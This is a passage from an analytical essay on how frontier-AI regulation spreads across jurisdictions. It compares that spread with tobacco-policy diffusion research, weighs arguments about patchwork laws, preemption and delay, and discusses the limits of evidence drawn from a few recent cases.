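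Competition can also work in favor of regulation. Once enough large markets have similar rules, another country that adopts them adds little to companies' costs, and companies may prefer a copy of a familiar law to a new design. OpenAI's support for nearly identical state laws partly reflects this preference.

The complaint about a patchwork of laws carries over less well between countries because it depends on laws differing within a country or bloc. It is powerful in the United States, where states write different rules. In the EU it helped to justify regulation, since one European law spared companies from having to follow 27 national ones. British ministers cannot complain of conflicting regional laws on frontier models, but they make a related argument when they ask to wait for international rules. This argument is harder to answer because no parliament can produce an international agreement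 alone, and the wait has no set end.

American opponents have added a call for preemption to the complaint. According to Shipan and Volden, the tobacco industry did the same, deliberately seeking weak state laws that would override stricter local ones. AI companies' defenders can fairly answer that a federal law with strong duties would be different, and that frontier AI risks cross state lines, unlike restaurant smoke. The tobacco comparison is strongest for proposals like the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return for preemption.

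On balance, opponents have the easier task. They usually need to win over only one veto player, and an argument for delay works in any country. Supporters need a majority at each stage and a proposal that fits the local system. Incidents reduce opponents' advantage by making delay look risky, but do not remove it.

### Few cases and shared shocks

These judgements are based on about a dozen national, state and European cases. Even with more than 30,000 observations, Shipan and Volden could separate the mechanisms only imperfectly. With so few AI laws, one unusual governor or election can change the pattern. Much of the evidence about campaign methods also comes from the campaigners, who have more reason to publicise a successful briefing than a failed one.

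The incidents of 2026 make the comparison harder still. If Britain, Australia and Japan all propose new duties within weeks of each other, they may be copying one another or reacting to the same events. Shipan and Volden had 25 years of data, so they could deal with this problem by allowing for nationwide changes in each year. But most of the important AI decisions fall within about two years, and many within a few months.

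It is too early to call a campaign a failure just because it has not yet produced a law. Sweden and Norway passed their climate acts nine years after Britain did, whereas ControlAI's British campaign began in late 2024 and its work in Congress is newer.
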